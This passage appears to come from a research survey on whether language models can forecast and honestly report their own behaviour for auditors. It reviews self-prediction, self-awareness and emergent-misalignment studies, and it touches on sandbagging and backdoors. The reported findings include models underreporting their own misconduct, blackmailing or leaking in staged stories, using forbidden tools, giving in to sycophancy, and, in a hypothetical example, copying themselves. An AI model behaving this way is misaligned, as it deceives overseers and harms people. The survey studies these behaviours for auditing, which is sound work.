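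Next, the researchers fine-tuned M1 on 30,000 of these questions with the correct answers. They fine-tuned another model, M2, on the same number and mix of questions about M1. Both models then predicted M1's responses on six sets of tasks that neither had seen in this fine-tuning. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers scored their predictions against M1's most likely response.

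Before the training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself then rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, while Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

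Binder and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to some facts about themselves, meaning information that the model can use but an outside observer with the same behavioural records cannot. They considered whether M2 needed more examples, but GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

Further results also fit self-simulation well. M1 became better at predicting how likely its alternative responses were, although its training used only its most likely response to each prompt and so contained no information about those probabilities. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, a perfect predictor gives "a" as the second character a probability of 70%. On the animal task, a measure of the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after Llama trained on its own behaviour.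 For a different model trained on Llama's behaviour, the gap was 21.3.

After M1 (GPT-4o) had learned to predict itself, the researchers also fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where this changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A stored description of the old behaviour would have been out of date, whereas a simulation uses the model's current weights.

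### Privileged access or family resemblance

M1 may also have predicted its own behavior better than M2 did because M2 is a different kind of model. Llama and GPT-4o had different training data and may have different inductive biases. If a model relies on its own tendencies when it predicts another model, it will predict similar models more accurately than dissimilar ones.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised this objection and tested it on 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seed. They used pairs of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, of which only one is grammatical. They measured a model's direct preference as $\log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives a sentence, and its stated preference by asking it which sentence is better English. If a model has privileged access,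 its stated preferences should track its own direct preferences more closely than they track a near twin's.

The more similar two models were, the better the stated preferences of one predicted the direct preferences of the other. A model had no detectable extra advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, on which word best continues a text, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

The missing advantage is weaker evidence against self-simulation than it seems, because in one analysis by Song and colleagues, even perfect self-simulation would have produced no extra advantage. They measured the similarity of two models by the correlation between their direct preferences. If model A simulated itself perfectly, its stated preferences would equal its direct ones, so their correlation with model B's direct preferences would be exactly the similarity of A and B. A better reason to doubt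 that these models simulated themselves is that their direct and stated choices agreed only weakly, at around 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before training. Both studies could be right if fine-tuning teaches a skill that models otherwise lack. But the skill doesn't always depend on privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the M1 and M2 design to two eight-billion-parameter models, which judged claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Training improved their predictions substantially, but a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did.

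A useful next experiment would take M2 from a separate training run with the same data and design as M1. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study found that models trained this way have noticeably different weak points, so M2 might still fail to predict some of M1's behavior. If M1 predicted its own behavior better than M2 did, differences in data and design could not be the reason.

Lindsey accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are at modelling it, and he attributes this to privileged access to its own learned abstractions, the concepts in which a network represents its input. He doesn't think the results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing, so he prefers to call the ability self-modelling or self-simulation and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. Singh and colleagues agree that self-simulation can involve privileged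 access without any representation of the model's own states. In the Mount Fuji example, the network has to represent "Fuji" but need not represent the fact that it is thinking of Fuji.

An auditor can leave the question of awareness open, because a simulation without awareness could still give a correct forecast. It matters more that Binder and colleagues put the exact prompt into every question, because an auditor who has the prompt can simply run the model on it. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter definition of privileged access, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. The model's advantage disappears under that definition, because running a short prompt once takes about as much computation as asking about it. Self-simulation would be most valuable when the auditor can describe a situation but can't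 construct it, and Binder and colleagues' experiments did not test that.

### From one word to a long task

The properties that models learned to predict mostly depended on very short responses. An earlier version of the same paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), lists some properties that models predicted no better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. These included whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would name the main character of a story, and how long a response would be. A model needs only the first word of its response to know that the second letter of "Fuji" is "u", but a character's name might come many words into a story, and each word depends on the ones before it. *Looking Inward* suggests that a single forward pass probably can't simulate writing all those words.

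A model was also no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway its answers. Such predictions are closer to what auditors care about than predicting the second letter of a word. The fine-tuned models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so later models may not fail in the same way.

A model that reasons in writing doesn't have to fit everything into one forward pass, since it can write out each imagined action and then consider the next. But it can also make a mistake at each step. Suppose each simulated step matches the real one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that a whole course of $n$ steps matches is $0.98^n$:

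$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36, \qquad 0.98^{200} \approx 0.018.$$

If errors are independent, a simulation that predicts each step with 98% accuracy would get every step of a 200-step task right less than 2% of the time. Getting every step of a 50-step task right nine times out of ten would require about 99.8% accuracy per step.

An auditor rarely needs every step to be right, though. A model may open the folders in a different order from the one it imagined and still find the password and copy itself. Let $s$ be the probability that a simulation with at least one wrong step still reaches the real outcome. The forecast is then correct with probability

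$$0.98^n + (1 - 0.98^n)\,s.$$

If $s = 0.9$, this is about 0.94 for 50 steps and 0.90 for 200, and if $s = 0.5$, about 0.68 and 0.51. The length of a task matters much less when many paths lead to the same outcome. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the agents already on the message board joined in. A simulation could have got many details wrong and still predicted that an agent would probably take part, but only if someone had thought to include the board and its messages.

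Small mistakes in the simulation matter more when the outcome depends on one event, such as whether the model opens the folder with the password. The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. One wrong guess about what a folder contains could make every later step wrong, or a later file listing could correct the error.

Because a model's outputs are sampled, even a perfect simulation wouldn't always match a particular run. The model's answer should instead reflect the probabilities of the possible outcomes, which is hard when misconduct is rare. If a model copies itself in 1 run out of 100, a single accurate simulation will usually end with no copying, and the model will answer "I would not". That answer is right for 99% of runs but leaves out the 1% chance of copying. To notice a risk this small, the model would have to simulate the task many times or estimate the probability in some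 other way.

### Rates that no single computation contains

Auditors usually want to know how often a model misbehaves across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might be bad at reporting this even if they can predict a single response. When a model responds to one prompt, the forward pass that produces the response also represents the response's properties, so fine-tuning could teach the model to report them. A rate across many contexts is a property of the policy that would emerge only over many runs, so no single forward pass represents it.

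A pocket calculator can multiply any two numbers, but it doesn't store the share of products that are even. To find that share, someone has to do many multiplications and count the even results, or work it out by a separate argument. Similarly, the model in the earlier example copied itself in 6% of the 1,000 realizations, but each forward pass processes only one of those inputs, so no pass needs to contain the 6% figure.

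On this view, fine-tuning a model on its own rates of behaviour can only give it a stored fact to look up. This is Blandfort and Pawar's conjecture about their own results. They fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. Training on rates improved the models' reports of rates but not their predictions when the models were shown the exact test questions. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies. The conjecture would explain both results, but so would the simpler possibility that fine-tuning on one kind of question often doesn't improve answers to another.

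The fine-tuning also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict, so a model could accurately describe its earlier behaviour but not its current behaviour. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem, because the training succeeds only if the description is still true of the model it produces. By contrast, when the behaviour of Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o changed, its predictions partly changed to match, as one would expect if models predict single responses by simulation and rates by recalling a stored fact.

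The conjecture may be too strong for broad tendencies. A network could have one internal pattern that pushes it towards risk in many situations and is present in each forward pass. Lindsey mentions an experiment in which researchers produced risk-seeking behaviour by adding a single learned pattern to a model's activations, and the model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. That is some evidence that a model can report a general tendency. It doesn't show that the model could say *how often* it would take a risk, because that also depends on which situations come up. Blandfort and Pawar leave open whether access to activations could support broader self-descriptions.

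### When the answer is a decision

A model that says "I would refuse" may be stating a decision rather than making a forecast. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that when somebody asks whether we believe there will be another world war, we answer by thinking about the state of the world, without needing to examine our own minds. Singh and colleagues mention this as the "transparent" view of self-knowledge, on which we answer "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. The philosopher Richard Moran makes a similar point about action. Someone who asks a friend "Will you come tomorrow?" usually wants the friend to decide, and would find it odd to get an estimate based on how often the friend has turned up before.

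A model could treat the auditor's question in the same way. It might consider whether copying itself would be right, conclude that it would be wrong, and say "I would not". This answer does not depend on a prior fact about what the model would do, so premise 3 does not apply to it. If the model's disposition is unsettled, making this decision could even help settle it.

The value of such an answer depends on whether the decision lasts, which it can within one conversation. When Shkolnikov put a statement of the model's secret choice into its input, the model almost always kept to that choice. Lindsey found that some models also draw on earlier internal states that never appeared as text. He forced a model to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had added the pattern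 for "bread" to its activations before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. So these models seem to check a reply against a trace of what they were about to say.

That trace belongs to one conversation, and a stated decision reaches later sessions only if somebody carries it over. Even then, the model must recognize the situation it decided about, which may be difficult in a crowded inbox. It must also act on the decision, which the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested sometimes failed to do.

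An auditor can test whether a model's decision affects its behavior, however the model reached that decision. Suppose a model copies itself in 6% of staged runs, but in only 1% when the input includes its earlier statement "I would not copy myself". The statement then has some value as a commitment, even if it is a poor forecast. If the company includes it in half of the model's sessions, the overall rate would be $0.5 \times 6\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 3.5\%$. If the rate is 6% with or without the statement, the decision has made no difference.

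## How accurate models' predictions about themselves are

Premise 4 is that a model simulates itself unreliably. Researchers can check this by asking a model what it would do, measuring what it does, and comparing the two. This test scores only the accuracy of the answer, so a good guess from general knowledge scores as well as a good simulation.

Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve models on nine evaluations, counting three models twice because they ran them both with and without written reasoning. The models predicted their own behavior poorly, but how much we can conclude about their self-knowledge depends on the comparisons the researchers made.

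### Scoring a forecast

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers an exam question correctly and the user then insists that a different option is right. The researchers record how often the model abandons its correct answer in each exam subject. Others measure, for example, how often a model lies under pressure, picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points, or breaks an airline's rules for a persistent customer. The ninth evaluation puts the model in stories where it can blackmail somebody, leak documents, or let a person die.

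Each evaluation has a number of *conditions*, such as the exam subjects, and the model predicts its rate of the behaviour in each one. If $y_i$ is the measured rate in condition $i$, $\hat y_i$ the prediction, and a bar marks an average over conditions, the score is the correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}.$$

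Suppose a model gives in to the user 10%, 30% and 50% of the time in three subjects. If it predicts 0%, 10% and 20%, then $r = 1$, even though the predictions are 10, 20 and 30 percentage points too low. If it predicts 0% for all three, $r$ is undefined and the researchers count it as zero. So $r$ measures whether a model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it misbehaves more often. The researchers measured separately whether its predictions were too high or too low overall.

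The researchers also varied how much they told the model. Some questions only described the situation, while others included the model's measured rates in other conditions or the exact test items. For comparison, they asked the model many of the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well *other* models' answers about themselves predicted this model's behaviour.

| Information given | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves | A separate analyst model |
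|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| The model's own measured record | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

Measured rates are noisy, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation possible for each model and evaluation. When shown the exact test items, models typically reached only 27% of that maximum.

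More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, so the general question may be no better than the one about the model itself, but the latter clearly has no large advantage. The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, also used a model's record better than the model did.

### Whose behaviour the answers fit

The 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels some of their individual errors and gives them a slight advantage over a single model's predictions about itself. Comparing each model's answers separately with each model's behaviour avoids this. In that comparison, the answers correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25.

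In a smaller test on exam accuracy, six models predicted how well named models would do in each subject. The correlation between Llama 3.3's predictions about itself and its actual results was 0.07. The other five models' predictions about Llama 3.3 had correlations between 0.29 and 0.50 with those results.

Perhaps there was little about any one model to know. If every model finds the same subjects hard, general knowledge is all a predictor needs. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know by predicting each model's rates from the average *measured* rates of the others. If that prediction has correlation $r_{\text{pool}}$ and the highest possible correlation is $c$, the share of the measurable variation that is specific to the model is about

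$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

With $r_{\text{pool}} = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, for example, the share is about 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, so poor self-knowledge on exams means little. It was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, where models' predictions about themselves scored 0.11 even when they saw the test items. But those items showed only the opening of a long conversation, so the models may have failed because long conversations are hard to forecast.

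In the bias evaluation, models made decisions about things like loans and parole for applicants who differed in age, sex or race, and predicted how these differences would affect their decisions. This is a cleaner test because each decision took a single reply, the models saw the full question, and about 76% of the variation was specific to the model. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.26, whether models were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

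The models' answers weren't entirely generic. Answers based on the test items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour after controlling for other models' behaviour. Some of this correlation may come from reading the items well, which another capable model could also do.

### A flattering difference

Models answered differently when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, they gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates, so they weren't just giving low numbers whenever a question said "you". Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

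Models underestimated their misconduct most when it was serious. One evaluation pressures a model to use a forbidden tool when a safe one is available. Given only a description of the evaluation, every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool. These predictions were too low by 42 percentage points on average. In the stories about blackmail, leaks and deaths, models predicted misconduct rates near 0% even after reading the complete instructions and every email. In some versions of the story where a person could die, the measured rate reached 85%.

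Models were more likely to deny that they would misbehave when they were told more about what the researchers were measuring. When the question explained that the behaviour was picking a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to zero. Methods that survey researchers use to get honest answers to embarrassing questions did not help either. In one of these, the model gives only the number of items on a list that it would do. Researchers then compare answers for lists with and without the sensitive item, so they never have to ask about it directly. The resulting estimates did not correlate with the models' behaviour.

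The answers suggest that many of the denials may have been decisions or ideals, which would make them poor forecasts even if the model was sincere. When asked what it would do, a model often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave exactly 0%. When asked what a typical assistant would do, the same model estimated a frequency and explained why assistants tend to give in to confident users. In the original wording, 27% of paired answers had exactly 0% for the model itself and a higher rate for the general agent, while 3% had the reverse.

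Similarly, people typically think they are more likely than their peers to act generously, which can't be true of most people. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier than Thou"*, asked whether this is because people are too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, supports the second explanation. According to the article, people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own because they understand human nature better than they understand themselves.

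### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar compared six small and medium-sized models with three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on the four evaluations where this was practical. The larger models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher. With the exact items, the larger models averaged 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. The larger models' predictions also fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the larger models' own behaviour.

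This doesn't rule out an improvement with size. The plausible range for the 0.02 difference runs from −0.12 to 0.17, and the researchers' planned test did not show that the two groups were equally good. Across all twelve models, those with higher exam scores tended to give somewhat better self-reports, but twelve models are too few to tell whether this was chance.

The correlations also leave out some denials that were true. In the blackmail, leak and death stories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never misbehaved in 480 runs each, with or without written reasoning. The researchers had to drop these results because a correlation can't be calculated from rates that don't vary. A model that answered "I would not" was right about its behaviour in the test, although the researchers can't rule out that it behaved well because it recognized a test.

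### Training a model on its own record

Developers could try to teach a model about itself, but training it to report its behaviour can also change that behaviour (the fixed-point problem).

Take an invented case where a model gives in to pushback 40% of the time. Suppose that training it to report a rate of $s\%$ leaves it giving in $(20 + 0.3s)\%$ of the time. If its developers train it to say 40%, it will then give in only 32% of the time. If they start again from the original model and train it to say 32%, it will give in 29.6% of the time. The report is correct only when

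$$s = 20 + 0.3s,$$

which gives $s \approx 28.6$. A value like this, where the trained report matches the behaviour of the model that results from training, is called a *fixed point*. In this example repeated rounds get closer to it, but nothing guarantees that they will with a real model.

Blandfort and Pawar ran one such round on four models. Each model predicted its own tendency to say yes, measured by how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Training made the predictions much more accurate. The correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for a Gemma model, and from −0.17 to 0.72 for a DeepSeek model. But training also changed the tendency, by about 5 percentage points in Gemma and 27 in Llama, so Llama's new self-description was partly out of date.

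A model's predictions about itself can also become more accurate because its behaviour becomes more like other models'. After this training, Gemma's self-reports on the bias evaluation improved by 0.41. Predictions of Gemma's behaviour based only on other models' average behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma now behaved more like them. The remaining 0.29 or so could reflect knowledge specific to Gemma. The training produced no consistent improvement on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

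Training on single responses, as in Binder and colleagues' study, raised Llama's accuracy at predicting such responses from 45.8% to 73.6%. But it barely changed the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its general tendencies, which went from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Predicting the effect of a small change

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict if a particular edit to a prompt would change its answer, what its output would contain, or how likely it is to be right.

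Simple accuracy can be misleading here. If an edit changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model will be right 95% of the time by always saying "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a *dummy predictor*, which knows the model's overall pattern of behaviour but nothing about the particular case:

$$\text{skill} = \text{model's score} - \text{dummy predictor's score}.$$

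A model that scores 0.96 when the dummy scores 0.95 has a skill of 0.01. A model that scores 0.70 on cases where half the edits change its answer has a skill of 0.20, because the dummy scores only 0.50. The 18 models that Zeng and colleagues compared showed some skill but were far from perfect, and several smaller models beat stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer.

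One failure involved a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the right answer, 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. When the researchers showed the models the edit and asked whether it would change their final answer, both answered no.

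This error is surprising because the models had the exact prompt and only had to predict one number. A model that worked through the edited problem as it normally would should have reached 622 and noticed the change. Being asked about the edit may have made it less likely to accept the misleading statement than in ordinary use, in which case its answer described how it would respond when warned.

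The models also misjudged their own habits. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its solution to a programming problem would use at least one function from a list of standard built-ins, reasoning that most programmers would use one of them, `max`. Only one of its five sampled solutions did. Five samples are few, but the model's reasoning was about what programmers usually do, much as the sycophancy answers were about what assistants usually do.

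Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers about the model's behaviour. This improved the average skill of three open models from different families on material kept out of training. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Training on longer conversations with simulated users and tools improved two of the models on the main benchmark but made the third worse.

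The fixed-point problem doesn't seem to have mattered much here. The researchers usually measured the model's behaviour once, before training, and used those results as the correct answers throughout. Updating the answers as the model changed made no significant difference, apparently because training changed the relevant behaviour too little to make the old answers outdated.

The skill the models gained was not reliably self-knowledge. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could, but in another pair, Qwen and GPT-OSS, each model had an advantage in predicting itself. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on a model's general ability as on whether it is predicting its own behaviour.

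### Learning from counterfactual experiments

*Would this change your answer?* uses a wider range of behaviour, much of it from real conversations. An AI investigator looks for something unexpected in a model's responses, then edits the prompt in different ways to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the names of its inputs, `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returned 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names misled Gemma, which made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`.

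Each experiment gives a question with a known answer, such as "Would renaming these inputs change your description?" The researchers counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if the change was at most 15. They trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to answer these questions about their own responses.

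Both models also improved in a setting that this training did not include. The prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and the model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. The trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations. They also improved on questions from a separate source of simulated risky interactions.

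This is wider transfer than Blandfort and Pawar found, but the task was easier because the model could see its original response and only had to judge the effect of one specific edit. An auditor asking how a model would act with future access to a file system has no response or exact prompt to show it. The model also only matched Opus, so an outside model could have given equally good answers.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger Qwen model's accuracy at identifying when a hint had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. For other behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weak outside models predict what the trained models would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong.

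### When stated preferences predict behaviour

An auditor could ask what a model prefers instead of how often it would do something. If a model consistently prefers one outcome to another, it might act to bring that outcome about, including in situations it has not met.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' preferences affect their later behaviour. Slama and colleagues argue that a model can't *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test, in pursuit of its own aims unless its preferences affect what it does. Earlier studies had often told models how to act, so the models could have just been following instructions. At the UK AI Security Institute, Slama and colleagues instead measured five leading models' preferences about various entities and looked for effects on later behaviour, including donation advice and refusals.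 They did not measure sandbagging itself.

Blandfort and Pawar count this among the studies in which stated preferences predict behaviour in particular settings. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a simple example. The researchers told models to use a payment tool to send money to a recipient. The tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how often each model tried before giving up. All the models tried harder for some recipients than for others, and they tended to try harder for recipients they had said they liked. Their stated preferences were therefore somewhat informative about their persistence, even though the researchers had not asked them to predict it.

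Other results are less encouraging. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that models choose consistently between pairs of outcomes. They then offered models outcomes they had ranked highly as rewards for good work on essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, which other models judged. They conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference will motivate a model in other contexts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences from direct questions to predict models' choices in the last round of strategic games. The predictions differed from the actual choices, most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

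These findings are compatible. In the payment test, the model's stated preference was about the recipient of its action, whereas in the writing tasks the preferred outcome was a reward for an unrelated task. A stated preference may therefore predict how a model treats the thing it likes or dislikes better than it predicts how hard the model will work for a reward.

Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies of preferences and behaviour did not check how well *other* models' preferences or behaviour would have predicted the same results. If most models like the same charities, a model's stated liking could predict its behaviour without revealing anything particular to that model. Such a prediction is still useful to an auditor who only wants to know what the model will do, but it gives little warning about an unusual model.

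### Ignorance of facts that already exist

The behaviour in these tests was already settled, so unsettled behaviour can't explain the models' poor self-predictions, and those predictions aren't evidence for premise 2. Blandfort and Pawar measured fixed models on fixed test items many times, and left out results where the differences between conditions were too unreliable to predict. The remaining rates were facts about the models as they stood, and the models mostly failed to report them.

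To check whether short descriptions had led the models to imagine different situations from those tested, the researchers had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions. If this were the problem, the self-reports should have fitted behaviour in the new scenarios better than behaviour in the original test, but mostly they didn't. In the evaluation about picking wrong answers for points, the correlation was 0.18 with the original test and −0.02 with the new scenarios. Models also did poorly when they saw the exact items, even though this leaves nothing to imagine when the behaviour is a single reply.

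The results therefore support premise 4 fairly well for current models, but they are not evidence for or against premise 2. They also don't completely rule out concealment, although none of Blandfort and Pawar's ways of making admissions easier worked across models.

A study like this can also only score predictions about situations that somebody can stage. *Would this change your answer?* filters unstable behaviour out of its main evaluation, such as a story's character being named Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial change to the prompt. Its researchers don't expect anyone to predict such changes, though their main conclusions were the same without the filter. Whether a model will copy itself could depend on equally small details of a system that nobody has built yet.

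For some situations of that kind, testing a model in an approximation may predict its behaviour better than asking it what it would do. In the stories about blackmail, leaks and deaths, Blandfort and Pawar's best predictions came from having another model write similar stories from a short description and observing what the tested model did in them. The correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the tested model's own predictions when it could see the full text. When the story-writing model saw the original stories, the correlation fell to 0.27. That model copied the format of the originals closely but rarely recreated the pressure that had led to the misconduct. In most of the other evaluations, approximations were poor predictors, so an auditor who uses them for a new situation can't assume that good behaviour in the approximation will carry over to the original.

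## What a model can report before the behaviour appears

The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested were mostly poor at predicting their own behaviour. Other researchers have had more success by fine-tuning models to have one strong tendency and then asking them about it. Some of these models described the tendency correctly without any examples of it in the prompt. An auditor might therefore learn about a tendency by questioning a model before the model acts on it.

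### A habit that no training example names

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on many examples of choosing a gamble over a safe option, none of which described the choice as risky. In Lindsey's summary, the researchers asked how the model would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". They use *behavioural self-awareness* to mean a model's ability to describe behaviour it has learned, without training in describing it or examples of it in the prompt.

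Earlier experiments used models that had learned to take risks, write insecure code, or steer a user into saying a particular word. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on other models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They classed all of the risk-taking model's answers as self-aware, along with 82–85% of answers about insecure code and 56–72% in the word game.

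Some of the questions made it easy for the model to answer correctly. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is close to the choices in the training data, so a model that leans towards risk could answer "risk" without describing itself. Another question included a statement that the model had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way. An auditor can't write such questions without already knowing what to look for.

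Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models to choose between things like flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet surroundings. The models reported these preferences accurately, though general knowledge of what people want in a flat wouldn't have revealed them. Further training made the reports more accurate, including reports about decisions that the fine-tuning hadn't covered.

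These successes are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results. Fine-tuning on one consistent pattern gives a model an unusually clear tendency that it can report, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models for rates of behaviour.

### How a tendency can shape the answer

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple explanation for the risk-taking result. In their experiments, fine-tuning mostly had the effect of adding one fixed pattern, called a *steering vector*, to the model's activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, the fine-tuned model in effect uses

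$$h' = h + v,$$

where $v$ points in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. The pattern is therefore present both when the model chooses a lottery and when it answers a question about itself. For a model trained to play safe, the words that $v$ made most likely included "cautious" and "lowering". As in the experiment that Lindsey mentions, a steering vector alone was enough for the model to report its attitude to risk.

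A model can report a tendency of its own without having a general ability to examine itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk-taking and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions. A vector from one experiment produced self-aware answers in the other only about 10–22% of the time.

The risk-taking result shows that the model drew on something in its weights, since the interview contained no examples. Lindsey thinks the result requires privileged access, but anybody who had read the training choices would also have called the model risk-seeking, so the result doesn't show that the model knew more than an observer with its behavioural records.

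A model's self-report can also fail to match its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors to four small models, gave them two questionnaires and two gambling games, and compared the effects with those of random vectors. Vectors built from descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed play in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices in a game changed play in all 16 tests and had only weak effects on the questionnaires. Combining one vector of each kind, with opposite signs, usually made the models report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one.

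This result may differ from Betley and colleagues' because the tendency was less general. Vectors built from choices in one gambling game had only 7% as much effect on the other game, so they probably encoded habits like "turn over more cards". Betley and colleagues' models had learned from many scenarios that had little in common except risk. If this is right, models will be better at reporting broad tendencies than habits tied to one task.

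### Models that call themselves harmful

Emergent misalignment gives a test closer to what auditors care about, because the behaviour spreads well beyond the training examples. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. They then tried to realign the models by training them on correct answers or secure code.

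At each stage, the models' answers were scored for harmfulness, and the models were asked to rate themselves, for example as good or evil. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. The original models scored close to zero on both measures.

| Latest training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
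| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. None of the trivia examples were about good and evil, so the models' ratings reflected a change beyond the literal content of their training.

The trivia models are weaker evidence than the insecure-code models. They had learned to answer questions wrongly, so a model that previously called itself good may now call itself evil because that is the wrong answer. This explanation doesn't apply to the insecure-code models, which also rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did.

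The second row is worrying because an auditor who relied on the interview would have overestimated how well the repair worked. After training on correct answers, the models rated themselves as nearly harmless, but many of their answers were still harmful. The gap was mainly in the two smaller models. The researchers scored each model on the worst of ten answers to each prompt, which raises the harmfulness figures but doesn't explain why the self-ratings fell so much further than the harmfulness did.

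### Behaviour behind a trigger

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Conditional misalignment is similar, but it can arise without anyone intending it. In both cases, an auditor wants to know whether the model has a trigger and, if so, what it is.

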